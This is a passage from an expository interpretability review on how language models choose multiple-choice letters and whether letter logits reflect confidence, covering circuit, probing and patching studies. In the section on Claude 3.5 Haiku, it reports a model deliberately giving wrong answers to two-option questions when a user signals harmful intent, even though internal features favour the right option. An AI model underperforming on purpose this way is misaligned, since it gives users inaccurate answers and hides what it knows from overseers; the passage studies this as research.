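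After subtracting the averages, three dimensions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads, and patching attention computed from those three alone worked as well as using the full vectors. In one head that the researchers plotted, the keys for A, B, C and D sat at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each answer pointed towards the matching corner but were much more scattered than the keys. The researchers speculate that this scatter represents the model's uncertainty about the answer. They didn't test the idea, but if they are right, the query contains a graded form of confidence before the head writes anything to the letter logits.

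The query's three dimensions seem to represent a mixture of an option's position in the list, such as second, and its letter, such as B. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numerals 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly on the task and the correct-letter heads contributed nothing noticeable.

The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, as if something later in the network partly cancelled them. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that later layers might calibrate the model's confidence by weakening logits that are too strong. They didn't investigate this, and they list other possible causes, such as side effects of mixing activations from two prompts. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues later found in other models could have this calibrating effect.

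### Where the letters separate in open models

Wiegreffe and colleagues extended the work to models with public weights, mainly Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They tested the models on MMLU, on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, and on a synthetic task that separates knowledge from format. For example, a prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours. Every model could produce the word "yellow" without the options, so any errors in the multiple-choice version came from the format. Many models were nearly perfect on this version but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag, so their errors on those benchmarks came mostly from the difficulty of the questions and not from symbol binding.

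In Olmo, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was decisive. Patching the last position's vector there switched the answer to the letter from the other prompt, and a single attention head accounted for the effect. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then widened the gap between the chosen letter and the others. The feed-forward layers raised all four letters by about the same amount, which leaves letter confidence unchanged. Only one to four heads per layer had a noticeable effect on any letter.

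The process changed when the prompt labelled the options with unusual symbols such as Q, Z, R and X. In the middle layers, Olmo and Qwen gave some probability to A, B, C and D, even though the prompt didn't contain them. They then switched abruptly to the right symbols, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. Layer 29 also mattered when Wiegreffe's team patched from a prompt with lettered options into one with numbered options, with the right answer in the same position in both. The team suggests that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

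They also followed the synthetic task through the training of Olmo's base model. Accuracy went from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps the model ranked the right letter first by only a small logit difference, which grew substantially with further training. Since the prompt contains the answer to every question, the extra training can't have helped by teaching the model the colours. The size of the logit difference must therefore depend partly on how well the model has learned the format. Other factors must matter too, because the fully trained model's logit differences were smaller and more variable on datasets it found harder, even when it answered correctly.

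### Choosing an option before its letter

Both of these studies intervened mainly at the last position, so they could have missed a choice the model makes while still processing the options. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked at earlier positions in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark and 100 questions from a modified colour task, in which the prompt describes "this object" as white so that the model can't rely on knowing objects' colours.

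#### Scores at the line breaks

Wong and colleagues first trained a linear probe on the vector at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was the answer. They kept all four options of a question in the same set, either training or test. They measured the probe's AUROC across options and how often the right option scored highest of the four. Both measures were low in early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high to the end. Without retraining, the probe also separated right from wrong options perfectly in the colour task, from layer 12 onward in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen.

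At the line break after option A, the model hasn't yet processed options B to D, so the score there must reflect how well option A fits the question by itself. The vectors at the letters also contain some information about earlier options. For example, the vector at "C" depends on whether B was right.

The probe's target is somewhat unclear because Wong and colleagues describe it both as the correct option and as the option the model will select. On easy questions, these are nearly always the same. A high score might therefore mean that an option is right or only that the model will choose it, and the difference affects whether the score could reveal an error.

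#### Position first, letter later

A second set of probes predicted the winning option from positions after all four options. At the line break after the last option, the probes could already decode the winner in intermediate layers, but at the tokens of "Answer: (", their accuracy was low until it rose sharply in the later layers.

In an ordinary prompt, the first option is always A, so these probes could have been detecting either the option's place or its letter. To separate these, the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in their original order. In the earlier liquid metal question, mercury might still come first but have the letter C. Without retraining, the probes at the last line break still identified the winner's place in the middle layers, but they failed to identify its new letter at any layer. Near the end of the prompt, the probes identified the new letter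 almost perfectly in the late layers, while their accuracy for the option's place collapsed.

So the network represents "the first option" before it represents "C". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also changed the symbols or the order of the answers in multiple-choice questions, as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, they found evidence that models compute an index for the right option and then look up the symbol at that index. In the middle layers, information about the order moves from the right symbol's position to the last token.

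The same division appears in simpler tasks where a model has to recall which attribute goes with which entity. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests for it by reversing the order of two entity–attribute pairs, which changes the right answer's slot but not the answer itself. If a head retrieves the slot, patching in its output from the original prompt should make the model give the wrong attribute, the one that now occupies the old slot. This effect was concentrated in two heads in the first layer. A separate test for heads that retrieve the attribute itself swaps the attributes and leaves the entities in place.

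#### What patching the scores does

To find out whether the model uses the line-break scores, Wong and colleagues patched them between pairs of prompts. They made the second prompt in each pair by swapping either the letters or the texts of the correct option and one other. They patched either the whole vector or only the score, which is the vector's component along the probe's direction, and matched options across the prompts either by text or by letter. The table gives the share of the original letter's logit that each patch recovered.

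| What they patched | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Score alone, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole vector, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole vector, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the score is coupled to the letter, but a simpler explanation is that the model chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose mercury is option A in the first prompt and option B in the second. Matching by text gives mercury's high score to mercury, which already has a high score, so nothing should change. Matching by letter gives the high score to gallium, which is now option A, and gallium's low score to mercury. The answer should then move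 back to A, and to a large extent it does. On this reading, the second row is good evidence that a single number per option helps to determine the letter, though less so in Qwen.

The third row suggests that the line-break vector also contains the option's own letter or place in the list. Copying mercury's whole vector from the prompt where it was option A to the prompt where it was option B largely restored the logit of A. Some information for symbol binding therefore seems to be available early, at each option, although the letter of the winning option appears late.

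The evidence for an early decision is weaker than the evidence for early scores. Wong and colleagues could decode the winner's place at the line break after the last option, but when they also patched the directions that their winner probes used there, the effect on the answer was negligible. The effect became large only at the final token, the opening bracket, where it sometimes exceeded 100%. One possibility is that the final token receives the four scores directly from the four line breaks, and that the comparison that determines the answer happens there. The researchers caution that their two kinds of patch changed different numbers of dimensions, which makes the results hard to compare.

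#### Heads that read the line breaks

Separate evidence suggests that the last position takes information from the line breaks after the options. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov et al., 2024) studied 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each attention head, it multiplied the query at the last token by the key at the line break after each option, and counted the option with the largest product as the head's answer. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate heads were mostly in layers 12 to 21. Removing all the heads that were more accurate than chance reduced the model's own accuracy to near random.

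Answers read from a single attention head were often more accurate than the model's letter choices. Without solved examples in the prompt, the same model scored 59.1% on MMLU by letter and 62.5% by the best head. On HellaSwag, the scores were 39.2% and 64.0%. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, the head was slightly less accurate than the letters on both benchmarks. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy was due to the format.

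These figures call for caution because the researchers used labels for 5% of the questions to pick the best head for each dataset, while the model's own answers used no labels. They also left out the positional part of the attention calculation, so the product isn't exactly the quantity the head uses. Every question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never right, and the model may sometimes have chosen their letters. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the final letter scores contain all the information the model has computed about the options.

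### Why a score for each option can't be the whole mechanism

Models can't answer every question in the way these results most simply suggest, which is by scoring each option's correctness at the end of that option and choosing the highest score at the last position. Correctness sometimes depends on text that comes later. Suppose a prompt asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors and the first option is "rock". Whether "rock" is correct depends on whether the second option is "paper" or "scissors", which the model hasn't read yet. The same problem arises if the question comes after the options, because the line breaks that end the options can't contain scores for a question the model hasn't reached.

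Models can still answer some questions when the options come before the question. In an informal experiment with Llama 3 models, the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version got 98.6% on ARC-Easy with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. For three combinations of model and task, all with accuracy above 90% in both formats, the experiment also compared the attention heads with the largest direct effects on the right letter, taking enough heads to cover 80% of the total effect. The lists for the two formats were nearly identical, and the strongest heads came in the same order. This suggests that the models don't switch mechanisms when the options come first, which makes line-break scores impossible, so those scores may not be the main mechanism when the question comes first either.

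The experiment covered only one family of models, and a list of heads with direct effects doesn't fully describe a mechanism. The same heads could use correctness scores in one format and something else in the other, or the scores could act indirectly through earlier heads. The second possibility is serious. If symbol binding is a separate, later step, we would expect the heads with large direct effects to be the same in both formats, because those heads write the letter. A list like this could easily leave out a head like Chinchilla's main content gatherer, which had a small direct effect and a very large total effect.

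The results also depend on the choice of cases, because requiring 90% accuracy in both formats selects models and tasks that don't need line-break scores. In other cases, the order made a big difference. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one set of questions when the options came first, although its instruction-tuned version rose from 41.8% to 74.8% on one set. We would expect a drop as large as the first if that model normally relied on scoring each option as it read it, but the drop could also mean that the model had seen few prompts in that order.

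The most plausible conclusion is that models use line-break scores when the prompt allows it and can also compare the options with the question at the last position. Both methods could feed into the same letter-writing heads.

### Features for correct answers in Claude

Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism using sparse features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that picked out B responded to a match between features on the tokens of 1945, which the researchers labelled "correct answer", and features at the last position, which indicated that the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, but only when computing the heads' keys. This shifted the model's answer, which supports the mechanism and gives some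 evidence about what happens when the right option and the chosen letter differ.

How the model computes the "correct answer" features is mostly unexplained. They seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the matching phrase in the question, but error nodes hid the details. The mechanism was clearer for simpler yes-or-no questions. In a prompt about whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" responded directly to a match between the banana and the stated colour, and "discordance heads" responded to a mismatch. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with "yellow". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, and scaling up the output of one of them could flip the answer.

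If similar heads evaluate the options in a multiple-choice question, the model can detect that an option fits without first producing its own answer. Each option would then get something like a separate check, which the model could also use when it assesses its answer. But Kamath and colleagues didn't trace these heads in a multiple-choice prompt or relate their activity to confidence.

A follow-up note from the same company, which the researchers describe as preliminary, found that a "correct answer" feature can be more active on the right option even when the model chooses the wrong one. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The feature was still more active on the right option than on the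 wrong one in 93% of the questions, though its activity on the right options was lower overall than without the statement.

The disruption happened in the attention heads that select the answer. A feature associated with refusing and redirecting requests interacted with features for harmful phrases and lowered the heads' attention scores, so the wrong option often came out ahead. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. In this setting, the gap between the letters would reflect a competition between correctness and harm, and letter confidence alone couldn't separate the two. However, this dissociation was caused by withholding an answer, so it doesn't show that the "correct answer" feature would still favour the right option when the model makes an honest mistake.

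### From option scores to letter confidence

If the letters take their strength from an earlier comparison, some information can get lost on the way. Suppose one attention head attends only to the four options. Before the softmax, the right option has a score of s and the others have 0. Suppose also that the head raises each letter's logit by 10 times its share of the attention. The logit difference between the right letter and any other is then

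gap = 10 · (exp(s) − 1) / (exp(s) + 3)

| Lead of the right option, s | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the letters | 3.0 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

Raising the lead from 1 to 2 doubles the gap, but raising it from 5 to 8 hardly changes it, so leads of 5 and 8 would produce almost the same letter confidence. Adding the same amount to all four scores also leaves the gap unchanged, just as it does with the letter logits. A real model may lose less information than this example, because it combines many heads, and a head can attend to other tokens when all four options score badly. But the earlier scores could still contain information about confidence that the letters don't.

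Later components can also add activation to the letters that didn't come from the comparison between options. Chinchilla's single-letter heads and Olmo's growing margins during training are both examples. Two questions where the top option has the same lead could therefore produce different letter confidence.

This order of events makes the shared-source account more plausible, because the scores at the line breaks and the comparison at the last position could be the shared source. The letter-strength account could still be true, since a model could compute detailed option scores, convert them into letters, and then base its stated confidence and its decision to abstain on the letters alone. These results support the knowing-state account less, because a score for how well an option fits isn't a judgement about whether the model has the knowledge to answer.

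The obvious next test is on questions the model gets wrong. Most of these experiments used easy questions or selected cases where the model was right, so they provide little evidence about the scores behind a confident mistake. A researcher could compare the four line-break scores for wrong and right answers with equally high letter confidence. If the wrong options lead by as much as the right ones, the error was already present before symbol binding, and the line-break scores would be no better than letter confidence at detecting it. If the wrong options lead by less, or if all four scores are low, the model had information about its mistake that letter confidence didn't reflect.

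## The case that confidence is the relative strength of the letters

The letter-strength account assumes fewer components than the other two. A model that answers by letter has to compute a score for each letter anyway. If those scores contain everything the model could use to judge its answer, a separate state for judging it would be redundant.

How language models are trained gives some reason to expect confidence to be the relative strength of the letters. In training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its average penalty is lowest when these probabilities match how often each token comes next. This should make the letters' probabilities calibrated. If A has a probability of 0.7 on a two-option question, the logit difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and this one number would both determine the choice of A and measure how likely A is to be right. Kadavath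 and colleagues found well-calibrated letter probabilities before fine-tuning, which is consistent with this account.

Calibration doesn't prove the account, however. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* that a rough preference score can also be calibrated if it happens to predict correct answers. They tested the more specific claim that the logit difference behaves like the internal evidence of an ideal decision-maker.

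### Statistical decision confidence

*Confidence and certainty* (Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs, 2016) proposes that confidence is the probability that a decision is correct given the evidence. *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* (Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, 2016) starts from the same definition and derives what an experimenter should observe if a decision-maker computes this probability.

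The first-order model from the moving-dots example is a simple case. With A and B in place of right and left, the decision variable is

x = d + noise

where d is the true evidence, positive for A and negative for B, and can now be weak or strong. The sign of x decides the answer, and confidence is P(correct | x), which rises with the size of x. In this model x is a sufficient statistic, meaning that a decision-maker who has x can't improve its estimate of being right by consulting anything else. The ambitious version of the letter-strength account is that the logit difference is x, or at least always rises and falls with it.

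Since x is hidden, Kumaran and colleagues looked for four signatures that the logit difference should show if it tracks x:

1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A grows.
2. The logit difference, A minus B, rises with the evidence for A.
3. Among equally difficult questions, the model is right more often when the logit difference is larger in size.
4. As questions get easier, the size of the logit difference grows on correct answers and shrinks on errors.

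Almost any score that helps choose the answer would show the first two. The last, called the folded-X pattern, is less intuitive because we might expect an easy question to produce strong evidence whether or not the answer is right.

The arithmetic shows why it doesn't. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and A is correct, so d is zero or positive. An answer is wrong when x falls below zero. The average strength, meaning the average size of x, is

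correct answers: d + φ(d) / Φ(d)

errors: φ(d) / Φ(−d) − d

where φ(d) is the height of the bell curve at d and Φ(d) is the area under the curve to the left of d.

| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Average strength on correct answers | 0.80 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Average strength on errors | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

When d is 2, an error requires noise below −2. Noise that extreme is rare, and noise far beyond it is much rarer, so most errors fall just below zero. On a plot of strength against d, the lines for correct answers and errors start at the same point, then the line for correct answers rises and the line for errors falls.

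The same model explains why strength should predict correctness among equally difficult questions. An answer of strength s is right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2ds)). When d is 1, answers with a strength of 0.5 are right 73% of the time, and those with a strength of 1.5 are right 95% of the time.

Hangya and colleagues list some of the same properties but add two about probabilities, that confidence equals accuracy and that average confidence is exactly 0.75 when the evidence favours neither option. The second holds when difficulty varies evenly over a wide range, because a confidence of Φ(|x|) is then spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 on neutral questions. A logit difference isn't a probability, so Kumaran and colleagues could check calibration only after fitting a temperature, and they didn't use the 0.75 prediction as a signature.

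People can show these patterns too. *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016) describes experiments in which five trained listeners judged which ear was receiving faster clicks, and 27 untrained people judged which of two countries had more inhabitants. Both groups rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and their ratings showed the folded-X pattern.

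### Simple visual decisions

Kumaran and colleagues tested four models that accept images. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly, while Gemini Flash 3 reasoned first. The main tasks were to say which of two patches of visual noise had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. For the contrast task, the models answered with the letters M and V, which swapped sides on half the trials. For the other two tasks, they answered with words such as "ABOVE" and "BELOW", so the results concern answer tokens in general, not only option letters.

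A person who looks at the same picture twice has slightly different internal evidence each time, but these models give the same logits for the same picture. The researchers therefore made many pictures at each difficulty level that differed only in details irrelevant to the question, such as the random texture of the patches or a shift of a few pixels. These details changed the logits, which substituted for the noise in a person's internal evidence.

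Choices and logit differences generally followed the evidence, though several models were biased towards one answer. When two circles were the same size, Qwen would have chosen "BELOW" only about 12.5% of the time. Gemma 4's bias in this task was so strong that its accuracy was 51%, and the researchers left that result out.

The size of the logit difference also predicted which answers were right among pictures of similar difficulty, in every combination of model and task analysed. For Qwen on contrast, the difficulty of the picture predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the logit difference with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. For Gemma 4 on shapes, however, difficulty was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.908 compared with 0.815 for the logit difference. In that case, the answer scores left out much of the information an outside observer could use to predict errors.

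The folded-X appeared in all but one of the combinations. The table gives the slopes that the paper lists in full, along with two from the city task described below. Each slope measures how the size of the logit difference changes as the evidence gets stronger. The units vary between rows, so only the signs are comparable.

| Model and task | Slope on correct answers | Slope on errors |
|---|---|---|
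| Qwen, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen, circle size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3, contrast | +48.7 | about 0 |
| Gemma 3, shape | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemma 4, shape | +150.9 | −34.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3, contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 |
| Qwen, city populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3, city populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |

The exception is Gemma 3 on contrast, where the logit difference on errors neither fell, as the theory predicts, nor rose. Kumaran and colleagues therefore treat this result as neutral. That seems fair, because the logit difference still predicted correctness at fixed difficulty in the same task.

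Gemini Flash 3 needed a different procedure because once a reasoning model has written its conclusion, the logit difference saturates and no longer distinguishes strong answers from weak ones. The researchers cut each chain of reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for the answer there. Accuracy at that point didn't differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning. So a reasoning model's letter scores may contain useful confidence only before the model states its answer, and a model that judges itself afterwards would have to get its confidence from another source.

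### Comparing cities from memory

The visual tasks involve no stored knowledge, so the more relevant test is the one where the model had to name the more populous of two cities, labelled A and B. The researchers built 50,000 such comparisons and measured the evidence as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two populations, so a city with twice the population of the other scores 1.

Qwen got 61.8% of the comparisons right. The population ratio only weakly predicted its individual choices, presumably because the model's memory of a city's size is often vague or wrong. Qwen still showed both of the more demanding signatures. Among pairs with similar ratios, it was correct more often when the logit difference was larger, and the folded-X was present.

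Qwen also chose A on 65% of the pairs, so part of its logit difference was a preference for that letter. For Gemma 3, the researchers presented the pairs in both orders, which stops a preference for one letter from favouring either city overall. The folded-X appeared there too, with a steeper slope on errors than Qwen's.

The logit difference separated Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. This is consistent with the letter-strength account, because the model of x predicts a very similar value. If all the pairs were equally hard, a noisy variable that gave the right answer 62% of the time would have an AUROC of about 0.60. We would therefore expect a low AUROC if Qwen had little information about the cities and the logit difference reflected all of it. We would also expect one if Qwen had further information, such as whether it had good data on either city,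 that didn't affect the logit difference.

### Declining to answer

If the letter gap is the model's confidence, it should also influence what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Qwen on the contrast task. They showed the model the picture, the question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose A to output the answer or B to abstain. They told it to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct.

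The model abstained on 87.7% of trials. Its original answers were right 92.2% of the time, and the answers it output were right 99.95% of the time. The size of the original logit difference predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the picture's difficulty. Adding difficulty to the logit difference raised the AUROC only to 0.843. A rule that abstains whenever the logit difference is below a threshold matched the model's decisions on 91.6% of trials.

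Kumaran and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the logit difference governs abstention almost exactly as a threshold would. The threshold rule agreed with the model on 91.6% of trials, but two policies that both abstain on 87.7% of trials agree about 78% of the time by chance. If the rule abstained as often as the model did, it picked out only about two-thirds of the answers that the model chose to output. Some other influence, or noise, must account for the rest.

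The model also didn't follow the 60% instruction. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so it rejected many that it should have kept. The researchers chose 60% because more permissive prompts made the model output nearly all its answers and stricter ones made it withhold nearly all of them. Abstention therefore seems to follow the order of the logit differences much better than it follows any probability of being right.

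This experiment is also correlational. The model saw the picture again when it decided whether to abstain, so its decision could have come from the letter gap, from a fresh comparison of the two patches, or from an earlier representation that feeds both. (The same group's four-phase abstention study does intervene on confidence.)

### Blurred scenes and visible difficulty

The folded-X disappeared in a harder visual task based on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions that require some reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues blurred the pictures by varying amounts and asked Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 whether two groups contained equal numbers of objects, or whether a particular object was present.

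The logit difference still helped predict correctness. Adding it as a predictor alongside the amount of blur raised the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. For example, the AUROC for Qwen's counting questions rose from 0.666 to 0.726. The improvement remained after the researchers controlled for features such as the number of colours and how crowded the scene was, although they couldn't fit every version of this analysis for Gemini's counting questions.

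On correct answers, the logit difference grew as the pictures got sharper. On errors, the slope was roughly flat in three of the four analyses and slightly positive for Qwen's counting questions. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this doesn't refute the theory. Contrast and size have a direction that favours one answer or the other, but blur only removes information, and no one knows how the model turns a blurred scene into evidence for "yes" or "no". Until that is known, the theory doesn't make a firm prediction about errors.

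They don't consider a more specific explanation from research on people. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, show that the pattern depends on the decision-maker not knowing how difficult each item is. In their example, a driver in heavy rain is trying to see whether a traffic light is red or green. The driver has evidence about the colour, but can also see that the rain makes any judgement of colour unreliable. An ideal decision-maker would use both pieces of information.

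Suppose the decision-maker knows d exactly, apart from its sign. Its confidence in an answer of strength s is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2ds)). At d = 1, an error of the average strength given earlier (0.53) has a confidence of 0.74. At d = 2, the average error is weaker (0.37), but its confidence is higher, at 0.82. At d = 0, confidence is always 0.5. Confidence now rises with d on errors as well as on correct answers, although the decision-maker still computes an exact probability. Hangya and colleagues mention the same restriction on their proof, and recommend mixing easy and hard items so that nobody can work out the difficulty from the order.

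Rausch and Zehetleitner found that the human studies divide along these lines. Confidence on errors tended to fall when the stimulus mixed evidence for the two answers, as with competing click rates or the populations of two countries. It rose only in studies where the experimenters varied difficulty separately from the answer, for example by changing how soon a second image covered the first.

Kumaran and colleagues' tasks divide in much the same way. The contrast, circle-size and city-population tasks all pit evidence for one answer against evidence for the other, while blur is a separate and visible property of the picture. In Rausch and Zehetleitner's simulations, the slope on errors goes from positive to negative as information about difficulty becomes less reliable, so we would expect a flat slope from a model with rough information about how blurred the picture is. However, blur might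 instead shrink all the logit differences, whether the answer is right or wrong, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations. Qwen was so biased towards "yes" that the researchers analysed only questions where "yes" was correct. All its correct answers were therefore "yes" and all its errors were "no", so the bias could also account for some of the difference between them.

This objection matters beyond blurred pictures because x alone is not enough to compute the best estimate of being right if the model has separate information about how hard a question is. In the simulations, confidence that used information about difficulty was never less accurate than confidence that ignored it, and it was more accurate when the information was reliable. An internal state that tracks whether the model has learned much about two cities would be this kind of information. The letter-strength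 account can still be right if the model combines everything into the letter scores, so that the gap between them shrinks when the model has little information. But that would depend on how the particular network works, since statistical decision confidence doesn't guarantee it.

### What the four signatures can establish

Kumaran and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that a heuristic score, such as one that mixes in irrelevant information, wouldn't generally produce the two stricter signatures. In the worked example, the strength of x alone produced the folded-X, without any calculation of a probability. This pattern appears whenever the answer depends on the sign of a score, the score rises with the evidence, and unrelated influences spread the score by about the same amount at every difficulty level.

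Irrelevant influences can supply that spread. Suppose a model's logit difference reflects both the populations of two cities and how often each city appears in its training text, and that the second influence is unrelated to which city is larger. If this influence and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, their combined standard deviation is about 1.41. The average strength of errors at d = 0, 1 and 2 is then 1.13, 0.83 and 0.64, which is still a folded-X. In the visual tasks, irrelevant details of the pictures were the only source of variation at a given difficulty level. Kumaran and colleagues discuss a case where familiarity is mixed into the evidence, and say that the signatures need not hold there. But they could easily hold, and then an experimenter wouldn't notice the mixture.

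The test could still have failed. If the spread of the logit differences had doubled between d = 1 and d = 2, the average strength of errors would have risen from 0.53 to 1.05. A model with many firm misconceptions about easy questions might behave like this. So the results show that, in these tasks, errors on easy questions mostly had small logit differences. Whatever the explanation, this is useful to a developer who wants to catch errors from the letters' logits.

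The signatures also can't distinguish a real probability from raw evidence strength. *Modality independent or modality specific?* (2023), which compares confidence in visual and auditory decisions, describes the two as Bayesian and evidence-strength models. Their predictions differ when the reliability of the evidence changes. With d = 1 and a noise level of 1, an answer with a strength of 1.5 is right 95% of the time. If the noise level doubles, an answer with that strength is right only 68% of the time. A true probability would fall to match, but a measure of raw strength would stay at 1.5. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that they varied strength and reliability together, so they can't tell whether the logit difference is closer to a probability or to raw strength. If it is raw strength, the model would need separate information about reliability to convert it into a probability of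 being right.

All of these tasks also have just two possible answers, so there is only one gap between the letters. With four options, the gap can be measured in more than one way. In the mercury question, raising the logits of lead and tin to 1.5 would lower letter confidence from 0.74 to 0.60, but the gap between mercury and gallium would still be 1.5. The letter-strength account doesn't specify which measure the model would use to assess its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues' results don't settle this, because with two options all the measures rank answers in the same order.

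Kumaran and colleagues also don't claim that the logit difference is the model's only form of confidence. They write that verbal confidence may involve a further evaluation of the answer, and that it and the logit difference may sit at different levels of a hierarchy. Their experiments show that letter strength behaves like what Fleming and Daw call first-order confidence. The experiments didn't test whether second-order confidence is absent, which the full letter-strength account also requires.

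### Damaging the answer and the uncertainty together

Kumaran and colleagues also caution that their signatures concern what the logit difference does, not how the network computes it. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the computation by intervening inside the network to find out whether the parts of a model that produce a correct answer also produce its uncertainty.

They used eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets, mostly of factual questions. Two of the datasets, MMLU and ARC, were multiple-choice. To measure uncertainty, they trained a linear probe on the final layer's vector at the last token of the prompt. The probe estimated P(IK), the probability that the model will answer correctly. Its training data came from 32 sampled answers to each question. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they trained only the probe, so any information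 it used must already have been in the model.

#### Restoring and removing parts of the network

The first experiment used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researchers took questions such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?" and blanked out the tokens that named the subject, which usually left the model unable to answer. They then restored one internal vector at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer and the output of the probe recovered. If the same parts of the network are responsible for both, a vector that restores half of one should restore about half of the other.

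This prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases. Across the eight models, the match was better than chance at the 5% threshold in 403 of 414 tests. The points didn't lie exactly on a line, because most restorations affected the probe more than the answer.

In the second experiment, Teplica and colleagues replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer with zeros and compared the drop in accuracy with the change in the probe's average output. The two matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the match was often loose, with a median R² of 0.33. They also removed random sets of layers and estimated each layer's effect on accuracy and on the probe. The two effects correlated better than chance in all but one combination, but the R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.53.

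In 27 of the 38 combinations, the probe's average output also predicted the damaged model's accuracy better than chance, without any adjustment. So when damage made a model worse at answering, the probe's output often reflected roughly how much worse. Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty comes mainly from the process of answering rather than from separate reasoning about whether it knows the answer.

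#### Letter strength or a shared source

These results are only limited evidence against a knowing state with entirely separate machinery. Blanking out the subject of a question would also remove information that a separate state would need. A layer contains thousands of neurons, so two mechanisms could depend on it without sharing any neurons. The researchers also note that removing an early or late layer sometimes damages a model's ability to produce coherent language, which would affect almost any measurement.

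The letter-strength and shared-source accounts both predict the main finding. On the first account, uncertainty is the strength of the answer, so anything that weakens the answer must change the uncertainty. On the second, the answer and the uncertainty both come from an earlier representation, so damage to that representation, or to anything before it, must affect both.

Some details fit a shared source better. Information about the answer and information about uncertainty often reached the last position through attention heads in different layers. The correct answer to the Street View question is "Google", which also appears in the question. Restoring the vector at that word lowered the probability of answering "Google" below its level in the damaged run, but raised the probe's output. Teplica and colleagues suspect that the model has a mechanism for not copying words from the question,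 and this mechanism apparently affects the answer without affecting the uncertainty. If the probe had only measured the strength of the answer, its output should have fallen too.

Another reason to doubt that the probe just measures the letter gap is that the probe is linear. Suppose A leads B by 3 on one question and B leads A by 3 on another. The gap is the same size, but A minus B is +3 on the first question and −3 on the second. If +3 raises a linear probe's confidence score, −3 must lower it. A probe that works on multiple-choice questions must therefore use something other than the signed differences between the letters, although this could be as simple as the topic of the question.

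The multiple-choice results are too weak to lend this argument much support. The probes' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on questions the models got right and on questions they got wrong, was between 0.66 and 0.75 on MMLU and between 0.50 and 0.70 on ARC. Guessing would score 0.5. The causal tracing also left out every question where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, because there was too little probability to restore. Those questions include the confident errors, where the strength of the answer and a separate state of knowing would differ most.

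## What letter strength reflects besides knowledge

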